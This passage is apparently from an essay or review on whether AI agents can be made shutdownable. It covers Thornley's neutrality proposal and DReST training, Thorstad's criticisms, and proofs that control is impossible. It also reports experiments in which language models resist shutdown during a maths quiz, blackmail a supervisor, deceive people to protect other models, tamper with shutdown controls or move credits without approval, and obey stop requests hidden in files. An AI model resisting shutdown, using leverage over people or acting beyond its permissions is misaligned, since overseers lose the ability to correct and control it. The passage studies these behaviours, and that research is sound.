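### Where neutral agents might still resist

The argument works only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at one or more lengths, without a compensating gain at another. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, but considers exceptions. For example, an agent might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. It isn't trying to avoid shutdown, and would leave the button alone if the button were somewhere else. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

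A more difficult exception arises if the agent treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose a robot thinks that if it resists and is still running later, it must be capable enough to make 10 cups. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 across the two lengths, and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the robot resists. Thornley replies that succeeding with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. If feeble resistance scores 0 + 11, the robot will prefer it, and in his example this raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%. The reply is ingenious but relies on a detailed guess about how an agent would interpret its own success. His more practical suggestion is to make resistance less attractive to the agent, for example by training it to be even weakly averse to resisting or by pledging not to trade with agents that resist.

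A neutral agent can also raise its expected earnings given a late shutdown by changing which outcomes are likely to end in one. Suppose an agent has earned $2 and a coin is about to be tossed. On heads, it will earn nothing more before a late shutdown. On tails, it could earn another $3, but people will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, it can build a second robot that will resist on its behalf if the coin lands tails. Tails then accounts for a larger share of the cases with a late shutdown, so the agent's expected earnings given a late shutdown rise from $2.50 to $3.33, while its earnings given an early shutdown stay at $2.

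Thornley accepts that his agent would build the robot if doing so required a small enough sacrifice, but it would have to act before seeing the coin. After the toss, resisting would again mean accepting a loss just to change the probability of each length, and a neutral agent won't do that. He expects opportunities to commit in advance to be limited and to require sacrifices. The same feature of the agent's preferences violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. Thornley admits that the threat of money pumps might give the agent a reason to change its own preferences, though he expects such a change to be difficult, resource-intensive and easy for people to notice.

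*Corrigibility* also requires control to last as a system evolves, so it matters whether the agents that a neutral agent builds are neutral too. Thornley expects most of them to be copies, since parameters are easy to copy, and a copy of a neutral agent is neutral. To build a capable agent that isn't neutral, the original would probably have to train it, and so would face its own alignment problem.

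### Training agents to be neutral

An ordinary reward function often has a best policy that always takes the same action in a given situation, so it won't teach an agent to choose trajectory lengths at random. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through a series of rounds, without being able to observe or remember its earlier choices, and receives less reward when it repeats a length.

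A two-round example shows why this works. In each round, the agent chooses a short or long history and gets 1 point for collecting as many coins as possible in that length. If it repeats its first choice in the second round, it gets only half a point for that round. An agent that always chooses the long history gets 1.5 points. One that chooses at random with equal probability repeats itself half the time and averages 1.75. An agent that remembered the first round could switch lengths and get 2, so it wouldn't need to choose at random.

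Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids, and the agents learned to be both useful and neutral about how long they ran before shutdown. The researchers measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is highest when every length is equally likely. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a split of 90% to 10% scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. To measure usefulness, they divided the coins the agent collected at each length by the most it could have collected at that length, then averaged these fractions, weighted by how often the agent chose each length.

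Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to deep reinforcement learning agents and language models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are small by current standards. They also tested four language models in a setting absent from their training, where a model could accept a loss to influence when shutdown occurs. Neutrality should prevent this behaviour. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that DReST reduced the share of answers that influenced shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with fine-tuning on a conventional reward, and by 17 to 27 points on a follow-up test where the model had little to gain by influencing shutdown.

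So the training affects more than the choices it directly rewards, as the theory requires. But a fully neutral agent would never accept such a loss, so a 5-point reduction is well short of what Thornley's argument assumes. The smaller reductions also came from the test where models generally had more to gain, which is where people would most want the method to work. The models were only answering questions, not acting as agents with access to their own off switch.

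### What neutrality gives up

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform worse. In his grid example, a history normally lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five by pressing a button. In two steps it can collect one coin, and in five it can collect both. A conventional agent learns to press the button every time. A neutral one chooses each length half the time and does as well as it can within it:

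| | Always extends | Chooses lengths at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average coins | 2 | 1.5 |
| Usefulness score | 1 | 1 |
| Neutrality score | 0 | 1 |

Both agents get a perfect usefulness score of 1, because the score compares each history only with the best one of the same length. If the longer history offered 100 coins instead of 2, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins and still score 1. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

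He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he will be better off not having paid. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison, in which a shady character asks you for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether or not someone smashes your windscreen, you would rather have kept the $10, but you should still pay, because you prefer losing $10 to having a smashed windscreen. The neutral agent has no such preference between an early and a late shutdown, so by its own standards it isn't making a mistake.

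That is a good answer to the charge that the agent is irrational, but Thorstad is mainly concerned about the people using it. Unlike the agent, they prefer a hundred coins to one, and its indifference loses them money.

An example in Thornley's own paper shows that a neutral agent can choose an option with a much lower expected value. An agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance of early shutdown is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals, so working has an expected value of $100 and stealing has an expected value of $3. The neutral agent steals because stealing earns more whether shutdown comes early ($2 rather than $1) or late ($102 rather than $101).

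Some of the losses are avoidable. A neutral robot needn't be careless about traffic, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal. Being hit by a car doesn't change the length of the history in this sense, so the robot can prefer to wait until the road is clear. Thornley answers that people can shut down the agent that steals and retrain it to care about the law. If they make stealing worth $0 to it at the first step, it prefers to work. Developers would have to get neutrality right at the outset, but could then correct the agent's other preferences as often as needed.

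This is the main attraction of the proposal, and it works as long as people can notice and undo the agent's mistakes. An agent that steals $2 and then shuts down without resisting has done little harm, but shutting down can't undo a disaster that the agent causes at the first step. Whether the lost performance is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training, and Thorstad and Thornley disagree about that.

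## Do the general proofs that advanced AI cannot be controlled succeed?

Thornley and Thorstad disagree about how to build an agent that people can turn off, but both think it could be done. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that no design would let people fully control a sufficiently advanced AI system. He and several other writers offer general arguments for this, and present some of them as proofs. To judge each argument, we need to know what "control" means in it, because a proof that rules out one kind of control may not rule out the kinds people need.

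### Stricter definitions of control

In control theory, the mathematical study of how to steer machines and other changing systems, a system is controllable if the available inputs can move it from any state to any other. Suppose the coffee robot's owner has a dial that can warm or cool her kitchen and study each hour, always changing both rooms by the same number of degrees. We measure each room in degrees above the outdoor temperature, and both start at 0.

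If neither room loses heat, the two are always equally warm. The owner can reach 3 degrees in both, but never 3 in the kitchen and 2 in the study, so the system isn't controllable. If the study instead loses half its warmth every hour, she can reach any pair of temperatures (*x*, *y*) in two hours by adding 2(*x* − *y*) degrees to both rooms in the first hour and 2*y* − *x* in the second. For example, adding 2 degrees and then 1 leaves the kitchen at 2 + 1 = 3 and the study at 1 + 1 = 2.

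Few owners need this much. If the owner only wants both rooms to be comfortable, the first system is enough. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, use a definition closer to what she wants, under which one system controls another if it can influence the other to reach the states the controller desires.

Yampolskiy counts uncontrollability in the stricter sense as evidence against controlling advanced AI. But control theory shows only that some systems are uncontrollable. Someone would still have to show that every advanced AI system is one of them, in a way that matters to people. The Good Regulator theorem, which von Wendt and Ellen cite in a summary of Yampolskiy's paper, doesn't show this either. They take it to mean that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, and say that people can't model a superintelligence. But as Brcic and Yampolskiy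 point out, the theorem is about optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. An off switch, for example, can stop a robot without containing a model of its plans.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a kind of control that is specific to shutdown. Their agent acts, a person then either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent acts again. They call its policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

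- **Obedience.** If the person requests shutdown, the agent shuts down, along with any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she would expect to do worse if it carried on.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down leaves the person, on average, no worse off than some neutral level, which we can call 0.

They prove that such an agent never leaves the person below 0 on average. Caution makes shutdown worth at least 0 to her. If carrying on would be worse for her than shutdown, she asks the agent to stop and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good for her as shutdown.

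The need for caution is easy to miss because a robot can harm its owner without ever disobeying her. Suppose the robot has locked up her medicine and hands it over only while it is running. Keeping the robot on is worth −5 to her and turning it off is worth −20. A vigilant owner leaves it on, so she never asks it to shut down, but she would have been better off without it.

This definition describes how an agent behaves with a particular person. It doesn't assume that the agent maximises utility or even has preferences. It also permits some manipulation. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, the agent cures cancer and manipulates its user into giving it more computing power.

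A robot that never does anything is shutdown instructable, as long as it does no harm when off. So a general proof of impossibility has to show that no *useful* agent could meet the definition. Carey and Everitt found that no existing algorithm made an agent accept correction in all their plausible toy examples, but this doesn't show that such an algorithm is impossible.

### An order to disobey

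Yampolskiy asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He distinguishes four types of control with the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder |
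| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and pulls over at the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

Yampolskiy claims that none of these can guarantee both safety and control. His argument against explicit control is a paradox in which someone orders the AI system, "Disobey!" If the system obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has followed the order. He concludes that it is uncontrolled either way.

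The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every order that people can put into words. It assumes nothing about the machine's preferences, expected outcomes or intelligence, so it applies equally to a human soldier. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy list the result as proven "under degenerate conditions" and acknowledge that it holds for any attempt at explicit control over a sufficiently complex agent, including control of humans and self-control. They leave the question open for the other three types of control.

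People lose very little if they can't order an AI to disobey. An off switch, for example, has only two positions, and neither can be used to give that order. Carey and Everitt's definition requires the AI to obey a single request, which contains no contradiction.

### Does a difference in values mean a loss of control?

Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is about values. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy objects that these people would be so different from us that the system would be serving somebody else. He also claims more generally that as long as a superintelligence's values differ from ours, "we are not in control and we are not safe". He thinks the values must differ, because an adviser with our values would not be very useful.

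That last step is mistaken because, in the preference-and-outcome model, an agent's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences. An adviser can therefore be useful by knowing more. If the robot values coffee and vases exactly as its owner does, but only the robot has seen that the vase is now in the hall, it can give useful advice about which route to take.

The more general claim is true if "in control" means "served by an agent that shares our values", but false if it means being able to override an agent's actions or keep the results within bounds. The coffee-only robot doesn't care about the vase, but its owner can still protect the vase by locking it in a cupboard. An agent can also share its owner's values and be outside her control. Suppose the robot wants exactly what she wants, but thinks she is mistaken about the vase and ignores her request to stop. She can't stop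 it, even though she may be better off as a result.

Yampolskiy's concern about delegated control is still valid in a weaker form. If people hand over all their decisions, they can no longer correct mistakes, and a capable system could do great damage if its values were even slightly wrong. This is a good reason to keep an override, but it doesn't show that an override is impossible.

Yampolskiy quickly dismisses implicit and aligned control as intermediates between the two extremes that trade control against safety without guaranteeing either. A reader of the summary by von Wendt and Ellen objected that this doesn't support the claim that nothing in between can work. The reader also thought that the arguments depended on unusual meanings of words. Yampolskiy allows that people could give up some capability for some control, and that the resulting system might be very beneficial and carry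 only a limited risk. Elsewhere he adds that partial safety isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. Someone could reasonably refuse to build a system for that reason, but their decision would rest on the size of the risk rather than on a proof that control is impossible.

Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought the summary focused on some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. The best known of these results come from the theory of computation.

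### The halting problem

Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a predictor existed. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, runs forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops otherwise, so the prediction would always be wrong. This argument uses a trick similar to "Disobey!", but here it proves a substantial result.

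Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, use this result against a safety check for AI. They call a superintelligent machine "containable" if some control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and allows it to run otherwise. Their proof goes like this:

1. Suppose a checker can always tell, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people.
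2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Build a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful part only if *T* stops. So it harms people exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
4. The checker could therefore tell us whether any program stops on any input, which is impossible. So there is no such checker.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't use the preference-and-outcome model. The program in step 2 has no preferences and makes no choices. The theorem applies to spreadsheets and video games as much as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety.

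To extend their result from programs in general to a superintelligent machine, the proofs assume that the machine can simulate any program on any input, and that its language includes an operation that harms people. A checker for such a machine would have to handle every program the machine might run. But the owner doesn't have to let the machine run every program to the end. If a timer cuts off the machine's planner after ten seconds, the planner and timer together always stop, even if the planner contains a program whose halting nobody can predict.

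She can limit some kinds of harm the same way. A simple controller between the planner and the wheels can keep the robot from moving faster than walking pace, whatever the planner computes, and engineers can check the controller without understanding the planner. The robot could still drive slowly somewhere it shouldn't.

The definition of "containable" also requires the checker to let every harmless program run, which is more than safety requires. A checker can be perfectly safe if it blocks any program it cannot verify as harmless. It will then reject some harmless programs, and the most cautious version rejects them all. Its practical value depends on how many useful programs it can approve.

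### Checking one program instead of all of them

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to alignment and concludes that no procedure can evaluate an alignment property for every AGI system over all inputs. It notes that the theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, but argues that safety concerns what a system does, not its source code.

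Safety is a property of a program's behaviour, but a property of how the program is built can guarantee it. For example, engineers can build a robot's program so that every command to the wheels passes through a speed limiter. A checker can confirm this by following the connections in the program, and if the limiter works, the robot never exceeds walking pace. The checker will reject some programs that lack a limiter but would never have made the robot go too fast, but engineers can write one that it accepts.

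*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some systems are safe although no proof of their safety exists within a given formal framework. This is another reason to expect a reliable checker to miss some safe systems, but it doesn't show that the system people want to build is one of them. The claim in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is about every safe program, but people only need a rulebook that certifies one useful program.

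Alfonseca and colleagues consider the objection that engineers could build only programs they can verify. They reply that verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. A superintelligence that helped with epidemics or poverty, they argue, would need powerful sensors and would take the state of the world as its input. They also point out that it would be written in a language that can express any program.

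The programming language isn't the obstacle, since people can write a program that prints "hello" in the same language. The rest of the reply is much stronger. Nobody has a formal definition of "harms humans", and a proof about a program applies to the outside world only as far as the engineers' model of the world is right. The robot's verified controller will still let it drive over the old cable, which might start a fire. For a large neural network whose developers can't say how it works, a proof covering everything it might do seems very far off. But these are claims about how hard the engineering is, and the halting theorem doesn't support them. Even if they are true, people could still verify smaller parts, such as the circuit that cuts the power.

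To show how hard checking can be, Alfonseca and colleagues describe busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The best five-state program they knew of ran for 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians did not yet know whether about 40 others ever stopped. No general method can answer this question for programs of every size, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a proof that a computer could check. People can therefore sometimes answer the question for the programs they care about, even when no method works for all programs.

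Yampolskiy has a related argument, which Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise as the claim that people can't precisely and consistently predict what a superhuman system will do, even if they know its final goals. They add that the proof allows for predictions that are imperfect but good enough. We can expect a strong chess program to beat us without knowing which moves it will make, and we could know that the robot will stop when its owner presses the switch without knowing where in the house it will be.

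### Side effects that no control loop can catch

Remmelt Ellen, who co-wrote the summary of Yampolskiy's paper, has a different argument that he learned from his mentor, Forrest Landry. It is about what a system's parts do to the world over a long time, and it is meant to work whatever the system prefers. Ellen defines general AI as machinery that learns and that can maintain itself and produce its own parts without people. He treats control as a feedback loop, which detects what is happening, models it, simulates what will follow, compares the result with what it should be, and corrects the difference. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

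1. Parts wear out, so the machinery has to keep making new ones. It also keeps learning new code. Its components therefore change over time.
2. Each component affects its surroundings in countless ways, and a control loop can detect and correct only a small fraction of these effects.
3. Some of the effects help the components that cause them to survive or to be copied. Those components become more common, as in natural selection, although nobody planned it.
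4. Machines thrive in conditions that would kill people. Making silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, for example, while finished chips run best in the cold.
5. So the machinery gradually changes the planet to suit itself, and people die out.

Ellen calls this process substrate-needs convergence. It differs from instrumental convergence, which relies on an agent planning to get what it wants. He thinks extinction would necessarily follow, and quotes Landry's estimate that it would take less than 500 years.

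Several readers replied that an intelligent system could prevent this. One argued that a system with the right goals would notice the danger and design successors with enough error correction to keep themselves aligned. Ellen answered that error correction works well for a flipped bit, because the correct value is known, but that errors are much harder to define in a neural network's behaviour. He also does not think intelligence is enough. For example, the parasite *Toxoplasma* makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, although a rat is far more capable than the parasite.

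Another reader asked where the logical necessity came from. He said that machines could use the rest of the solar system, and that a civilisation can restrain itself for a very long time, as Hindus in India have done by not eating cows. Ellen replied that a population of components doesn't decide anything as a whole. Even if some left for space, others would stay, because staying takes fewer resources. Ellen also thought that a few thousand years of religious custom was too short for a good comparison, and that people and cows need nearly the same environment.

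Another reader thought Ellen had asserted, rather than proved, that selection would overwhelm every attempt at control. Ellen replied that selection acts on all of a component's physical effects, while a control loop acts only on those it can sense and process, which are always fewer.

This is true, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking any individual air molecules. To keep people alive, a control system would have to keep conditions such as the oxygen in the air and the poisons in the water within certain ranges. Untracked effects are dangerous only if they add up to a change in one of these conditions, and someone may then be able to measure that change. Ellen himself says that control is always incomplete and that the question is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary, which comparing the number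 of effects doesn't answer.

He also argues that inspection makes things worse by removing the harmful components it can detect and leaving those it can't. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful variant of some component becomes 1% more common each year. If inspectors remove 5% of the copies every year, its numbers fall by about 4% a year (1.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.96) and halve about every 17 years. If inspectors never detect it, it doubles about every 70 years and is 145 times as common after 500 years. So Ellen's argument requires variants that escape inspection for centuries and whose combined effects go unnoticed until it is too late to act. That might happen, but it depends on facts about manufacturing, copying and measurement, and he doesn't prove that it must.

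One of his critics similarly argued that the considerations support at most "practical unsolvability", not logical impossibility. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. He may be right that a serious chance of this outcome would justify restrictions. But his argument is also limited by his definition of general AI as self-sufficient machinery. Machinery that still depends on people for its power stations and chip factories doesn't meet that definition, and people could in principle stop supplying it. The argument therefore has little bearing on whether they can control such a system.

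The preference-and-outcome model doesn't help anyone make or answer this argument. The harm, like the fire from the old cable, doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so Ellen's worry deserves attention even from people who expect to give AI systems good goals.

### A small chance of infinite value

The forum post *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* does rely on the model. Its first premise is that if an outcome has infinite utility, any action that might lead to it is worth taking, however unlikely the action is to succeed. Its second is that an agent should give such an outcome a probability above zero, because nobody can prove that none exists. The writer concludes that any agent that realises this will seek power to reach the outcome, whatever goal people gave it.

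Readers objected that infinite value is an assumption, and that a highly capable system needn't care about infinite outcomes. The writer answered that scientists haven't ruled out an infinite universe. But an infinite universe needn't contain anything of infinite utility to the coffee robot. If the robot's utilities run from 0 to 100, a one-in-a-trillion chance of the best possible outcome adds at most 0.0000000001 to the value of an action, so a robot that loses 0.1 by hiding its off switch won't hide it to gain that chance.

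The argument needs an agent whose utility has no upper limit. Tiny probabilities can sway such an agent even if every outcome has finite utility, because someone can always describe an outcome valuable enough to outweigh its low probability. An agent that assigned a prize infinite utility would prefer any chance of it, however small, to a guaranteed coffee, which Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition rules out.

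Suppose we allow infinite utility anyway. Any action with some chance of the infinite prize and no chance of an infinite loss has infinite expected utility, whether the chance of the prize is 99% or one in a billion. If an action also has some chance of an infinite loss, its expected utility is undefined. The robot might stumble on the prize even if it leaves its off switch alone, so hiding the switch and leaving it alone can both have infinite expected utility. In that case, the robot has no reason to prefer hiding the switch.

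## Do present AI systems behave as the model predicts?

Whether an agent has a reason to resist shutdown depends on its preferences, and only experiments can show what present systems do. Since 2025, researchers have interrupted language models during tasks and counted how often the models carried on. Because any behaviour fits some utility function, these counts are informative only if rival explanations predict different results.

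Suppose the coffee robot drives on after its owner asks it to stop. It might prefer outcomes with more coffee, as the argument from instrumental convergence assumes. It might prefer staying on for its own sake. Or it might have misunderstood, and thought she wanted her coffee first. Two changes to the situation help to separate these explanations:

| Why the robot drives on | If it has already delivered the coffee | If the owner makes her request unmistakable |
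|---|---|---|
| It prefers more coffee | It stops | It drives on |
| It prefers staying on | It drives on | It drives on |
| It misunderstood her | It stops | It stops |

The last column needs a qualification because the robot may also care about obeying. Suppose it values finishing the delivery at 10, and counts defying a vague request as a loss of 4 and defying a clear one as a loss of 15. It will then drive on after a vague request and stop after a clear one, even though it understands both. So if clearer instructions end the resistance, the robot may have misunderstood the earlier ones, or it may give clear instructions more weight. Resistance that continues after a clear instruction is more informative, because it counts against a misunderstanding.

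### A maths quiz with a shutdown warning

The best-known test uses a maths quiz. As Thorstad reports, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

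Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction".

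The high rates without an instruction to comply are weak evidence, because the models had been told to finish the problems and, as Thorstad notes, had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt them. Grok 4's results are harder to explain as a misunderstanding. If it had only been unsure which instruction took priority, the line about interfering with the task should have removed that doubt, but it made little difference. The fall from 67% to 2% looks more like a strong instruction outweighing the task.

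*Existential Indifference* (2026) says the same research included more than 100,000 trials, and reports a highest rate of 97% under explicit instructions not to interfere, compared with Thorstad's 72%. The two figures presumably come from different versions of the prompt, in which case the wording strongly affects the rate.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, found that clearer wording eliminated resistance to shutdown in a similar quiz with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, all models from 2025. Their prompt said that shutdown took priority and that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. All three models complied, even when the prompt said that a more capable system would replace them and that they would be wiped. They also complied without the clearer wording when the request to shut down came after they had handed in their answers.

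A model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when it faced deletion, so the results are good evidence against a strong preference for survival in those three models, at least in a quiz. They don't show whether the models had misunderstood or had preferred finishing the task until a clear instruction outweighed that preference. The difference matters because a preference for finishing could also lead a model to do other things that its users don't want and didn't think to forbid, and an instruction about shutdown wouldn't cover those.

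Thorstad uses the quiz to examine what he calls the Empirical Argument. According to this argument, some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations, so without substantial intervention some future systems probably will too, and some of those will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad accepts that future systems may sometimes resist, but thinks the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion about catastrophes. The systems that resisted harmed nobody by continuing the quiz. This was also a single study of one task, most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions reduced the resistance.

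His point about harm seems the strongest. If a model understood that continuing would be disastrous, it would have a reason to stop that was missing from the quiz. The complaint about relying on a single task is weaker now that researchers have run much broader tests, although their results mostly support his caution.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 4, released in May 2025, access to invented emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

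Lynch and colleagues also tested a version where the models had no explicit goal and the replacement system would pursue the same aims. Most of the models still used blackmail. This is better evidence of a preference for staying on than the maths quiz results, because shutdown would not have set back the company's work.

The blackmail scenario gave the model a secret, a deadline and someone to threaten, and a model that has learned from a great deal of fiction may just be continuing the story. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko point out in *Instrumental Choices* (2026) that role-play tests can leave it unclear whether a model is showing how it would behave in real use or playing a part. They add that behaviour in the blackmail experiments changed with cues about whether the situation was a test.

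According to *Existential Indifference*, Migliarini and colleagues (2026) look for self-preservation by swapping roles. A model judges whether a newer system should replace the one in use, sometimes playing the current system and sometimes the candidate. If it invents costs of switching when it would be replaced, and dismisses equivalent costs when it would be the replacement, the merits of the upgrade can't explain the difference. The model's skill at playing its assigned role still could, since people in those positions often argue the same way.

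A preference for one's own survival doesn't explain every case either. The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), a machine-written summary of research from two Californian universities, reports that models deceived people to stop them from shutting down *other* models, without being told to. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025.

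### Changing one thing at a time

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues wanted to test models in more ordinary situations and to find out which features of a situation lead models to break rules. They gave seven computer tasks to ten models available in spring 2026. In one task, the model has to submit some analyses before the machine it is working on shuts down. It can ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, it can cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from a different team without approval.

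Each task had eight versions, and each model did every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The rates for six of the versions show what made a difference:

| Version | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, approved route works | 1.9% |
| Same, but the prompt calls success critical | 1.9% |
| Same, but the rules are vague | 6.7% |
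| Rules allow the shortcut, and it helps | 8.1% |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, approved route is blocked | 17.6% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two versions that allow the shortcut, because their rules are the same. The models take the shortcut far more often when it helps with the task. We should expect this if they choose it as a means to an end, and it counts against the idea that they simply like meddling with controls. The rate also rises steeply when the models can't finish by the approved route. Blocking that route also changes the tasks in other ways, so the exact size of the increase may not carry over to other settings.

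Telling AI systems that success was critical did not change how often they broke the rules, which seems to conflict with a simple version of the preference-and-outcome model. If an agent weighs the value of success against the rules, it should break them more often when it values success more. But a sentence in a prompt may not change how much a system values success.

Ignorance of the rules explains few of the cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 and agreed that in 83 the model was using a shortcut for its task. In 74 of these it had tried the approved route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that stated the limits before it acted. The model may not have understood what it opened, though, and in some of these runs the rules did allow the shortcut. In a follow-up on the blocked version with two Gemini models, the shortcut appeared in 13 of 18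 runs. Reminding the models of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

Differences between models matter at least as much as differences between versions. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. In the budget task with the approved route blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and said that the finance department would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. So a capable model did not always break the rules when it had no permitted way to reach its goal. This supports Thorstad's point that we need to know how an agent weighs all its goals, not only that one of them favours resistance.

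### Interrupting ordinary work

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, published a test that covers many more tasks. *ShutdownMod* describes how to turn a recording of any AI agent at work into a shutdown test. The researchers cut the recording at some point, insert a request to stop, and see how a model responds.

The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench 2, and real developers' conversations from SWE-chat. They inserted six different requests at ten points in each recording and tested seven models from 2026, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests included a simple instruction to stop, a message that someone had cancelled the task, and a warning that the token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write, was nearly used up.

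A model working on a stranger's files has good reason to distrust a sudden order to stop, because the order may come from an attacker. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a digital signature on the order. The models could stop, postpone, refuse or check the signature first, and continuing to work also counted as non-compliance. Overall, they failed to comply in 3.6% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

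They had also run tests without the signature check, using fewer interruption points. On Terminal-Bench 2, the two sets of results compare like this:

| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
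| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Claude Fable 5 went from ignoring nearly a quarter of the requests to stop to obeying all of them. That change is hard to explain by a strong preference for finishing the work or staying switched on, but easy to explain if the model doubted who was asking. Biyani and colleagues also hid requests to stop inside files and query results that the models read during their tasks, where the right response was to keep working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Claude Fable 5 in one. So without a way to check who is asking, a model's low rate of non-compliance may partly reflect a readiness to obey anyone.

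Doubt about the source doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid, compared with 25.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench 2. In one example, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed shutdown because it hadn't submitted a fix it had finished.

The SWE-chat figure probably exaggerates the resistance. A separate program labelled the reasons that models gave. In 18.5% of the labelled non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model accepted the request and mentioned no unfinished work but chose "postpone", which looks more like a mistake in using the controls than resistance. In another 25.8%, the model said that its task came first, and in 8.0% it said that it had nearly finished. On SWE-bench Verified, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

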